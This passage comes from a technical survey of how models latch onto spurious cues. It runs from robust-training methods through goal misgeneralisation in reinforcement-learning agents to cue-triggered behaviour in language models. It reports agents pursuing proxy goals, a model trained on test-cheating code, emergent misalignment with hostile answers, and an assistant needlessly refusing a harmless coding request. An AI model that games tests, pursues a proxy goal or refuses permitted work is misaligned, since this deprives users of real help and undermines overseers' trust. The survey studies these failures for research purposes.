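$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$.

In the example with rules C and T, one group could contain the cases where the cue agrees with the label and the other the cases where it doesn't. Rule C is always right in the first group and always wrong in the second, so its worst-group error is 100%. Rule T has an error of 10% in both groups, so its worst-group error is lower than C's even though its average error is higher.

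This objective can fail when a large network memorises the training set, because training error is then close to zero for every group, including the worst, and there is little left to minimise. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa and colleagues found that the method failed for this reason until they added a stronger penalty on large weights or stopped training early. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

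Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, uses *environments* instead, meaning sets of training data collected under different conditions. With $\phi$ for the features and $w$ for the classifier on top of them, as in last-layer retraining, and $R_e$ for the average error in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{such that } w\in\arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\phi)\text{ for every }e.$$

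In words, the features must be ones for which the same classifier is the best choice in every environment.

In the coloured-digit example described earlier, this condition rules out colour. Under the logistic loss, the best classifier based on colour gives it a score equal to its log-odds, which is 2.20 in the environment where colour is 90% reliable and 1.39 in the one where it is 80% reliable, so no single classifier is best in both. The digit passes because its log-odds are 1.10 in both environments. Colour would also have passed if it had been 90% reliable in both. The exact condition is hard to optimise, so researchers use a penalty that approximates it.

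Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested whether such methods beat plain training in a fair comparison. Their test suite, DomainBed, covered nine methods and seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all but one of a dataset's domains, tested on the remaining one, and tried the same number of settings for every method. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

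How researchers chose the settings mattered a great deal. They can pick the settings that do best on held-out data from the training domains. They can also use data from the test domain, which gives an idea of what a method could achieve but isn't possible in real use. The first column of figures below is for settings chosen using the training domains only.

| Method | Average over seven datasets | Coloured digits, settings chosen on training domains | Coloured digits, settings chosen on test domain |
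|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |

No method beat plain training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. They suspect their plain training did well because they used a larger network, varied the training images and tuned the settings carefully.

This result is limited evidence about cues, because in six of the seven datasets the domains differ mainly in how the images look, so a method that removes a cue has little to remove. On the exception, the coloured digits, IRM did much better than plain training, but only with settings chosen on the test domain. Held-out data from the training domains still contain the cue, so they favour settings that let the model use it. Group DRO was also given only the domains as groups, while its successes on Waterbirds used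 groups that separated the cue from the label.

Later work has improved on these averages without settling how to choose a model. One difficulty is deciding what to aim for. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a rule that is wrong 30% of the time in every domain with one that is never wrong in half the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Plain training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, even though it may be useless in the domains where it is wrong half the time. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise called EQRM, which minimises an error level that a chosen share of domains should stay below. EQRM beat plain training and most other methods on five DomainBed datasets, although the same work warns that comparing averages can mislead.

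*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) found that versions of a model saved at different points in training can have similar accuracy on the training domains but differ in the quality of their probability estimates. Taking that quality into account when choosing a version improved the estimates on new domains.

Like last-layer retraining, the methods that work need someone to supply the missing information, as group labels, environments where the cue's reliability varies, or test data where the cue fails. A model will therefore usually keep using a cue that nobody has noticed.

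### How far prediction goes

Together, the experiments suggest that a model will rely on a cue most when the cue is simple or covers much of the input, when it is almost always right in the most recent training, and when the intended feature is hard to learn. The choice of optimiser also affects how much the model relies on the cue, but the effect depends on the task.

These factors fit some results that they weren't designed to explain. In the robot experiments, three of four models followed the camera angle, which alters the whole image, while the colour of a cup had little effect on the two models tested with it. But adding a towel to the background made one of those two follow the cue every time and the other only about a quarter of the time, and a developer couldn't have predicted which model would do which from the work on ease or reliability. So there are regularities here, as the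 first view holds, but they leave a wide range of possible behaviour for any particular model, as the third holds.

Applying the predictions to ordinary training is harder. Scimeca and colleagues could measure the complexity of colour because they had labelled every picture by colour and could train a network on those labels alone. Hermann and colleagues knew the availability of each feature because they had set it. A developer with a million photographs has neither such labels nor such control, and texture and shape in a real photograph aren't separate inputs that can be adjusted independently.

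Many of the experiments also use perfect cues, which may exaggerate the problem. Park and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the outputs of fixed image encoders, most of them trained beforehand on large datasets. When the texture in training matched the object 75% of the time, these classifiers got 44.9% of conflict images right, not far below the 56.9% they got with a random texture. With a perfect match, they got 11.4%. When Park and colleagues trained whole networks instead, the networks got only 8.8% right at a 75% match, so the same imperfect cue reduced accuracy much more when the network also had to learn to recognise objects.

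## Agents that keep their skills and pursue another goal

In *reinforcement learning*, a model called an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward.

When conditions change, an agent can lose its skills and, for example, get stuck behind an obstacle. Or it can keep its skills but use them to pursue something other than the intended goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. These failures are hard to tell apart in a classifier, which only gives an answer. An agent acts over many steps, so an observer can see whether it still jumps gaps and dodges enemies on its way to the wrong place.

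In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in the same agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order it didn't know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order, the agent followed that bot around the obstacles and kept losing reward, even though its observations included its reward. It scored worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

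The two failures also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of how its actions change the world and a learned model of reward. A better model of the world would probably make the agent less clumsy, but it also makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal if the reward model is biased.

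### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills but pursue another goal. They modified games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically so that agents can't succeed by memorising a few. Their agents were convolutional networks that took only the screen's pixels as input, and most trained on 100,000 levels.

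In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, the researchers put it in a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as it had in training. Going to the end and going to the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

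An agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. The trained agents missed it less often than that, so they probably didn't ignore it completely.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. An earlier version of the study, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the shares as 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 11%. Even a 2% share made agents much more likely to go for the coin, and higher shares increased this further. Two percent is much less than the ninth of the data needed in the example with rules C and T, because here the two rules do equally well on ordinary levels, so even a few exceptions give the coin rule an advantage.

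The first maze experiment was less encouraging. A mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around that corner, and made the region larger for each new agent. Performance improved, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This is likely because heading for the corner still brings the mouse close to cheese placed near it, whereas a coin placed anywhere in a level may be far from the agent's path.

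In the second maze experiment, the reward was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on location to find it. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials where the red line blocked the way to it. This is a failure if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things. The training reward was the same in either case.

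In the keys and chests game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and an agent did well by collecting every key it could. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

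Unlike the coin's position, collecting keys is a necessary step towards the intended goal. Agents also collect keys more often than they open chests, which may make collecting keys easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but left them caring about food and love.

### Two parts of one agent

These agents have an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge the actor's moves, so one might expect both parts to learn the same goal.

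Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun by giving the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned to value the end of the level, where there was always a wall.

They then made the end wall permeable. The actor continued to the right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. An actor with the same goal as the critic would have stopped there or come back. The critic's goal is therefore better described as "reach the wall" and the actor's as "move right", and neither had learned to seek the coin. A developer who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted where the agent would go.

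### Cases outside Procgen

Shah and colleagues looked for goal misgeneralisation in other settings, including language models. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten example dialogues. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression with two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2 to evaluate, it produced the question "What's 6?" before the answer, even though the prompt included an instruction to answer once the values of all the variables were known. Every example included questions, so the rule "ask at least one question, then answer" fitted the examples as well as the intended rule did.

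Shah and colleagues also list InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. They describe its learned goal as being informative even when that is harmful, whereas its developers wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. This example is closer to ordinary use, but with language models it is often harder to tell whether the training signal was correct. The same problem arises with models that track their grader.

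In one of their simpler environments, the shift between training and testing comes from the length of the episodes. An agent earns rewards for collecting apples and loses rewards when monsters catch it. It can also collect shields, which destroy monsters on contact. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which were long enough to include periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on episodes of 200.

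In the other, an agent earns rewards by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. Nobody changed the environment, but the agent learned continuously, and its own improvement caused the shift in conditions. Early in training, it was so unskilled that chopping faster was always better. As it improved, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the environment and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

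### Searching for the levels that matter

In several of these cases, a small amount of the right training data would have prevented the failure, but designers may not know which data they need. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose training that searches for it automatically. For a policy $\pi$ (the agent's rule for choosing actions) on a level $\theta$, *regret* is how much reward it loses compared with the best possible policy:

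$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. The proposed training minimises regret on the worst level:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta}\;G(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching the cheese, total reward on any level is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the corner on 99% of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner averages at most 0.01 less reward than the best policy. If training can stop within 0.02 of the best average, it may stop at this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training allows this kind of failure whenever levels where the two goals require different behavior are rarer than the margin of error in training. They don't prove that the failure will happen, since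 that also depends on which policies training tends to find.

Under the worst-level objective, the same policy does badly because its regret is large on any level where the cheese is far from the corner. The second theorem follows because the policy can observe the level, so some policy is optimal on every level and has no regret. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has regret of at most 0.02 on every level, and therefore on average over any mix of levels it meets in use. The objective uses regret rather than reward because some mazes are unsolvable. Training that focused on the levels with the lowest reward could concentrate on those mazes, where the agent has nothing to learn.

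In practice, training alternates between improving the agent and looking for levels where its regret is high. One method replays the highest-regret levels found so far, and another also edits them slightly. The researchers compared these methods with ordinary training on three tasks: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. They varied how often the training levels separated the proxy goal from the intended one.

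In the corner task and in keys and chests, ordinary training learned the intended goal only when about 10% of levels separated the goals, but about 1% was enough in the dish task. The 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at 1%. When it had exact regret values, the editing method worked in every task at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

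Calculating the best possible reward exactly requires a program that can find the best solution to every maze, which designers won't have for most real tasks. A more realistic method estimates it from the highest reward the agent has achieved on that level. This worked badly in keys and chests. In levels with few chests, the agent rarely earned a high reward by chance, so the estimate was too low and the agent's regret looked small. With these estimates, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

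The guarantee also assumes that training can include levels that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct on those levels. If every level the simulator can produce has the coin at the end, the search can't find one that separates the goals. Unlike Group DRO, searching for high-regret levels doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance, but someone still has to build a simulator that can vary it.

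### One goal after another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to predict which goal an agent will learn, which is a different problem from preventing it from learning a wrong one. Their agents trained on one goal or on two in sequence.

The researchers trained agents to move through small mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal that was red or black. This gave 108 agents, and other agents trained with a distractor object in the maze brought the total to 298.

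In the test, each maze contained two objects. With one new colour and two new shapes added, there were 24 objects, which make 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers counted how often it reached each object first.

They first checked whether an agent's choices formed a consistent order. They gave each object a score using the Elo method, which is also used to rank chess players, so that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. For 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training hadn't required this consistency, because no agent had trained on more than two goals.

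The agents' preferences also reflected their training. On average, they generalised more by shape than by colour. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young attribute the effect of shape to the biases of convolutional networks, but these networks don't always favour shape. Langosco and colleagues' convolutional agent mostly chose by colour, as did the convolutional network in the experiments with equally reliable cues. The particular shapes and colours probably matter too.

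Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred diamonds and blue objects. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature than if it had trained only on the second goal.

This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that one pass through new data nearly eliminated what their image classifiers had learned first. But Park and colleagues' test forced a choice between an old feature and a new cue, while Brown and Young compared agents that had gone through the first stage of training with agents that hadn't. An agent may choose its latest goal almost every time and still prefer blue more than it would have without the first stage. For most of these agents, the second stage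 also did little to discourage the old preference, because the old goal was no longer in the maze.

### Predicting the preferences

Brown and Young propose a model of how these preferences form, which they call *latent policy gradients*. It represents an agent by ten numbers, $w$, instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. An object is a list of features, $\phi$, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

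$$v=\phi\cdot Sw,$$

where the matrix $S$ determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how learning about one feature affects the others. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-v})$. The model simulates training as a series of small changes to $w$ that increase

$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second favours some randomness, which allows for agents that don't always succeed. When there is no distractor, each change to $w$ is proportional to

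$$(1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi.$$

This becomes zero when $v=1/\tau$. Brown and Young's fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so learning stops when the goal's value is 1.433. At that point, the agent reaches the goal 81% of the time.

Suppose an agent starts with $w=0$ and trains on a red cross until learning stops. The result depends on the matrix $SS^{T}$, whose entries show how strongly training on one feature changes the value of another. The fitted entries are 4.516 for red with itself, 8.882 for cross with itself, and −0.414 between the two. For the whole object, these add up to $4.516+8.882-2(0.414)=12.57$. The features then share the value of 1.433 as follows:

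$$v_{\text{red}}=1.433\times\frac{4.516-0.414}{12.57}=0.47,\qquad v_{\text{cross}}=1.433\times\frac{8.882-0.414}{12.57}=0.97.$$

The agent now values crosses about twice as much as red things, so it would choose a blue cross over a red ring more often than not. The red ring already has a value of 0.35, so if the agent trains on it next, training only has to add the remaining 1.08. The same calculation gives the second column below. The third column is for an agent that trained only on the red ring.

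| Value of feature | After red cross | After red cross, then red ring | After red ring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Cross | 0.97 | 0.79 | −0.23 |
| Ring | −0.11 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The agent that trained on both goals still values crosses, although the second stage didn't include any. Compared with the agent that trained only on the red ring, it values red more and rings less. Brown and Young observed these patterns. The lower value for rings resembles gradient starvation, since red already supplies part of the required value.

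The full model also fits a starting value for $w$, for a total of 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents. It correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of cases, again excluding near-ties. A version given only the last training stage scored 77.3%, and one given both goals but not their order scored 87.1%. Information about earlier training therefore improves the predictions considerably, but on average the order adds little. When Brown and Young counted only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects, the full model's accuracy was 79.0%.

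A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than a uniform guess. This gives some support to the view that generalisation is predictable. But the study used only one kind of network and one kind of maze. It also used a single random seed for each agent, so it can't show how much two agents with the same training history would differ.

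### Is the goal only a description?

One objection is that the word "goal" adds nothing to an account of what these agents do. For example, Gopher's unnecessary question looks like an ordinary shortcut, which can be explained without a goal of asking questions.

The researchers mostly accept that they are describing behaviour. Koch and colleagues say an agent has a goal if describing it that way helps predict what it does, and they don't assume that the agent represents the goal internally. Shah and colleagues take a similar position, but add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little more training or a better prompt would let it do the task well.

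Langosco and colleagues turn this into a formal test, which asks whether a goal explains an agent's path better than a fixed policy with no goal does:

$$\sum_R p(\text{path}\mid R)\,\eta(R)\;>\;\sum_d p(\text{path}\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $R$ ranges over possible goals, $d$ ranges over policies without a goal, and $\eta$ is how plausible each goal or policy was beforehand. In a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. For the path of an agent that moved at random unless it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they say the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

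The CoinRun actor is a fairly weak example of an agent with a goal, by the standard of prediction. It ran through the end wall, which suggests a habit of moving right more than an aim to reach a particular place. The mouse is a stronger example because the route to the corner is different in every maze and often includes detours, so no fixed habit of movement would get it there.

Brown and Young's coherence result is even better evidence that "goal" is more than a label researchers apply afterwards. Twenty-four scores fitted to some of an agent's choices predicted most of the held-out choices, including choices between objects the agent had never seen in training. Describing the agent as having a goal therefore helps predict what it will choose, at least between pairs of objects in small mazes.

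The agents could have consistent preferences without representing goals or planning how to reach them. Any system that responds to each object with a certain strength and moves towards the one that draws the stronger response will have consistent preferences. A moth that always flies to the brighter of two lamps would pass the same test. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a stronger concept, "internally-represented goals", for something inside the network that plays the role of a reward model. Researchers can't tell from choices alone whether an agent has such a goal or is merely drawn to crosses, which is one reason they have also examined the internals of CoinRun and maze agents.

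## Behaviour that language models attach to features of the prompt

The agents in the mazes had to infer their goal from rewards, whereas a large language model can read the task in its prompt and can often explain it. But developers still train the model on examples, and in those examples a feature of the prompt can correlate with a kind of response and so serve as a cue, just as grass does for cows.

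Developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant by *post-training* it on many separate datasets, such as one for writing code and one for refusing harmful requests. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that each dataset has quirks of format and wording, and that models learn to link these quirks to the behaviour the dataset teaches. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model evidently had the right sum, but something about the question triggered the contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless request for a PHP function, apparently because it contained words like "invoice" and "voucher".

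Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automated search. It builds prompts from combinations of features, such as "the query is in Russian", has a second model score how badly each reply fails, and then reuses the features that appeared in the worst failures. Of the 75 results from each search for unwarranted contradictions, 52% were genuine failures for Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The search selects for failures, so these are not failure rates in ordinary use. The failures persisted when the researchers reworded the worst prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. Failure rates fell only slightly and mostly stayed in the tens of percent.

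It is harder to show which feature is responsible. The training data of these commercial models isn't public, so Murray and colleagues could trace failures to the data only in Tülu 3, an open model. Planting a cue in the training data shows more cleanly whether it causes a behaviour.

### A tag that sets off a web search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model that could call a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, where a search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where Python helps. The researchers attached a tag to every question in one group and left the other group unchanged. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer, with a separate run for each tag.

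Six tags each suggested a tool but do not change which tool a question needs. The three that suggested searching were a made-up web-index number, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The three that suggested programming were the header of a Python notebook cell, the first line of a Python script, and the word "code" in brackets.

For the test, the researchers took questions that didn't need the tool in question and presented each one with and without the tag. If $\pi(T\mid q)$ is the rate at which the model calls tool $T$ on question $q$, the effect of tag $a$ is

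$$\Delta=\pi(T\mid q,a)-\pi(T\mid q).$$

The table shows how much the search tags raised the rate of needless searches on two sets of mathematics problems. DeepMath is the source of the training problems, and GSM8K is a set of easier word problems that the model hadn't trained on.

| Tag on factual questions in training | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index number | +19.9 points | +39.2 points |
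| Answer-format instruction | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
| "Reference" | +7.7 points | +20.1 points |

In models trained on the same questions without tags, the difference never exceeded 1.8 points, so the tags' effect came from training.

The code tags had no clear effect. When they accompanied the mathematics problems in training, they changed the rate of Python calls on factual questions by −0.3 to 5.2 points, but models trained without tags showed differences of up to 5.3 points on the same tests.

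Yang and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arose because a tag becomes linked to a tool only if the model is learning to use that tool well. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. But the code tags might also have been weaker cues, so the researchers swapped the tags between the two tasks. Code tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search. Search tags on the mathematics problems raised needless Python calls by at most 2.2 points. A strong effect seems to have required both a task that the model was learning and a tag whose meaning suited the tool.

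That second condition is some evidence against the idea that models which can read the task don't need cues. A web-index number and a notebook header would be equally arbitrary to a network trained from scratch, but this model had already learned from general text what such labels usually accompany, which probably made the matching tag easier to learn.

The competence explanation is less secure because it rests on two tasks that differ in many ways and on one small model with a single run per tag. A direct test would be to train the model on mathematics until it improved, then check whether the code tags began to work.

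The researchers also varied how many of the training examples with the answer-format instruction involved searching. When 100%, 90% or 80% of them did, needless searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7, 12.1 and 11.7 points. At 70% and below, the rise was at most 2.1 points. There may be a threshold between 70% and 80%, although single runs can't locate it precisely. Exceptions weakened the effect less here than in CoinRun, since about half of it remained even when 20% of the examples were exceptions.

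Scoring only the final answers can miss all of this. Suppose the model searches with probability $s$, and answers correctly with probability $p_1$ if it searches and $p_0$ if it doesn't. Its accuracy is

$$(1-s)\,p_0+s\,p_1=p_0+s\,(p_1-p_0).$$

If the model can ignore a useless search result, $p_1$ equals $p_0$ and accuracy doesn't depend on $s$. Rewarding correct answers then doesn't discourage searching, and measuring accuracy doesn't reveal it. On GSM8K, the model's search rate was 40.1% with the web-index number and 0.9% without it, but its accuracy was 83.0% with the number and 84.4% without. The habit is sometimes visible in accuracy, which on GSM8K was 81.6% with the answer-format instruction and 93.4% without it.

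To remove the effect, Yang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 for each unnecessary call from a reward of 1 for a correct answer. After this training, no search tag raised the search rate by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on the tagged mathematics problems was higher than without the penalty. Nobody had to identify the tag, which is an advantage over methods such as Group DRO. But the published results for this reward cover only mathematics, where a model that never searched would do just as well. Results on factual questions would show whether the model still searched when it needed to.

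### Two policies in one model

In the tool-use study, the tag led the model to take an unnecessary action in a task it could still do. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows a more extreme case, in which training a model on questions with one label makes it stop answering the same questions with a different label.

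The researchers put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice question and wrote replies for two personas. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each reply starts with the persona's name, so the researchers could see which one the model was using. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on 1,500 replies, split equally between the personas, until it replied as each about half the time.

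The model was then trained by reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded for correct answers. It came to reply as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B instead gave the opposite result.

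A simple model shows why. Treat the language model as a mixture of fixed policies, each with a weight $w_i$ and an average training reward $r_i$. The weights come from adjustable numbers $\eta_i$ through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

Training raises the average reward $\bar r=\sum_i w_i r_i$ by following its gradient, which gives

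$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

A policy gains weight if it earns more than the average and loses weight if it earns less. Suppose that under label A, Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns 0. With equal weights, the average is 0.3, so Alice's weight $\eta$ rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Alice stays above the average as long as Bob has any weight. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in general, the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one tends to zero. The equation does not depend on what a policy does under label B.

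In repeats of the experiment with three other language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, accuracy under the untrained label fell to zero each time. It also fell to zero when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. In another version, prompts included a year, and the personas answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on 2025 prompts made the model answer for 2025, and further training on 2026 prompts made it answer for 2026, but its accuracy on 2027 prompts stayed at zero throughout.

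Barzdukas and colleagues say they built the failure into their experiments. No persona answered under both labels or for 2027, so reinforcement learning could not select a policy that did. They present the experiments as existence proofs and don't expect natural failures to resemble them closely.

The equations also suggest what might happen if a better policy were available, such as a third persona, Carol, who answers under both labels. She gets the same reward as Alice on label A, so the reward can't separate them. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that among policies tied for the best reward, one that starts with more weight keeps increasing its lead over one that starts with less. If Alice and Bob start at 40% each and Carol at 20%, then by the time Bob has fallen to 1%, Alice has 88% and Carol 11%. The share of replies that answer under label B has dropped from 60% to 12%, although a policy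 that does the whole task was there from the start. If Carol starts ahead of Alice, Carol's lead grows instead. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it shows how much can depend on what a model tends to do before reinforcement learning starts.

### Asking for the behaviour in order to prevent it

If training can tie a behaviour to a feature of the prompt, developers can try to tie an unwanted behaviour to an instruction that they later leave out. Two groups proposed this method, called *inoculation prompting*, at about the same time. Developers add the instruction, which requests the unwanted behaviour, to the training prompts and leave the training responses unchanged.

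In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether describing a misleading cue in the training prompts makes a model rely on it less. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the others always scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this correlation. Training with prompts that said reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment made the model rely on ambiance much less when the test prompts left that statement out. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the cue. Statements about an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

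Unlike last-layer retraining and Group DRO, this method needed no examples in which the cue fails, only a description of the cue.

They also trained a model on programming solutions that cheat by passing the one visible test case and failing on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such solutions, the model later wrote more correct programs than it did after ordinary training on the same solutions. With two of the four prompt wordings, it did better than before training, although every example was a cheat. It may have learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions without picking up the habit of cheating.

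In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. The training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When later prompts lacked this instruction, the model replied in English, but still often in capitals.

They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. As in gradient starvation, updates shrink with the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is here the probability the model gives a Spanish reply. If the instruction raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9, the factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Like a strong cue, the instruction reduces the error before the model has learned to speak Spanish in general.

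Several results fit this account. In four settings, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction produced a behaviour before training and how well it prevented that behaviour afterwards. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt worded much like an effective one, but with no mention of flawed code, gave no protection. After they taught a model that a fictional persona speaks Spanish, telling the model it was that persona worked about as well as telling it directly to speak Spanish. A similar persona that writes in capital letters worked less well.

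The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording, however. Wichers and colleagues wanted to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" helped, but it was much less effective when "behave" was changed to "respond". Developers also need to know which behaviour to ask for.

The most consequential use of inoculation is to reduce *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user could also start giving harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, and the model still learned to write insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used inoculation on a much larger scale during reinforcement learning. *Conditional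 misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using the technique to train its Claude models.

### When the cue comes back

If inoculation works by tying a behaviour to the training prompt, a similar prompt should bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues tested this for inoculation and other ways of reducing emergent misalignment. They asked models open questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without features of the training prompts. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for three kinds of training that don't use a fixed inoculation instruction.

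| Model and training | Cue added to the question | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
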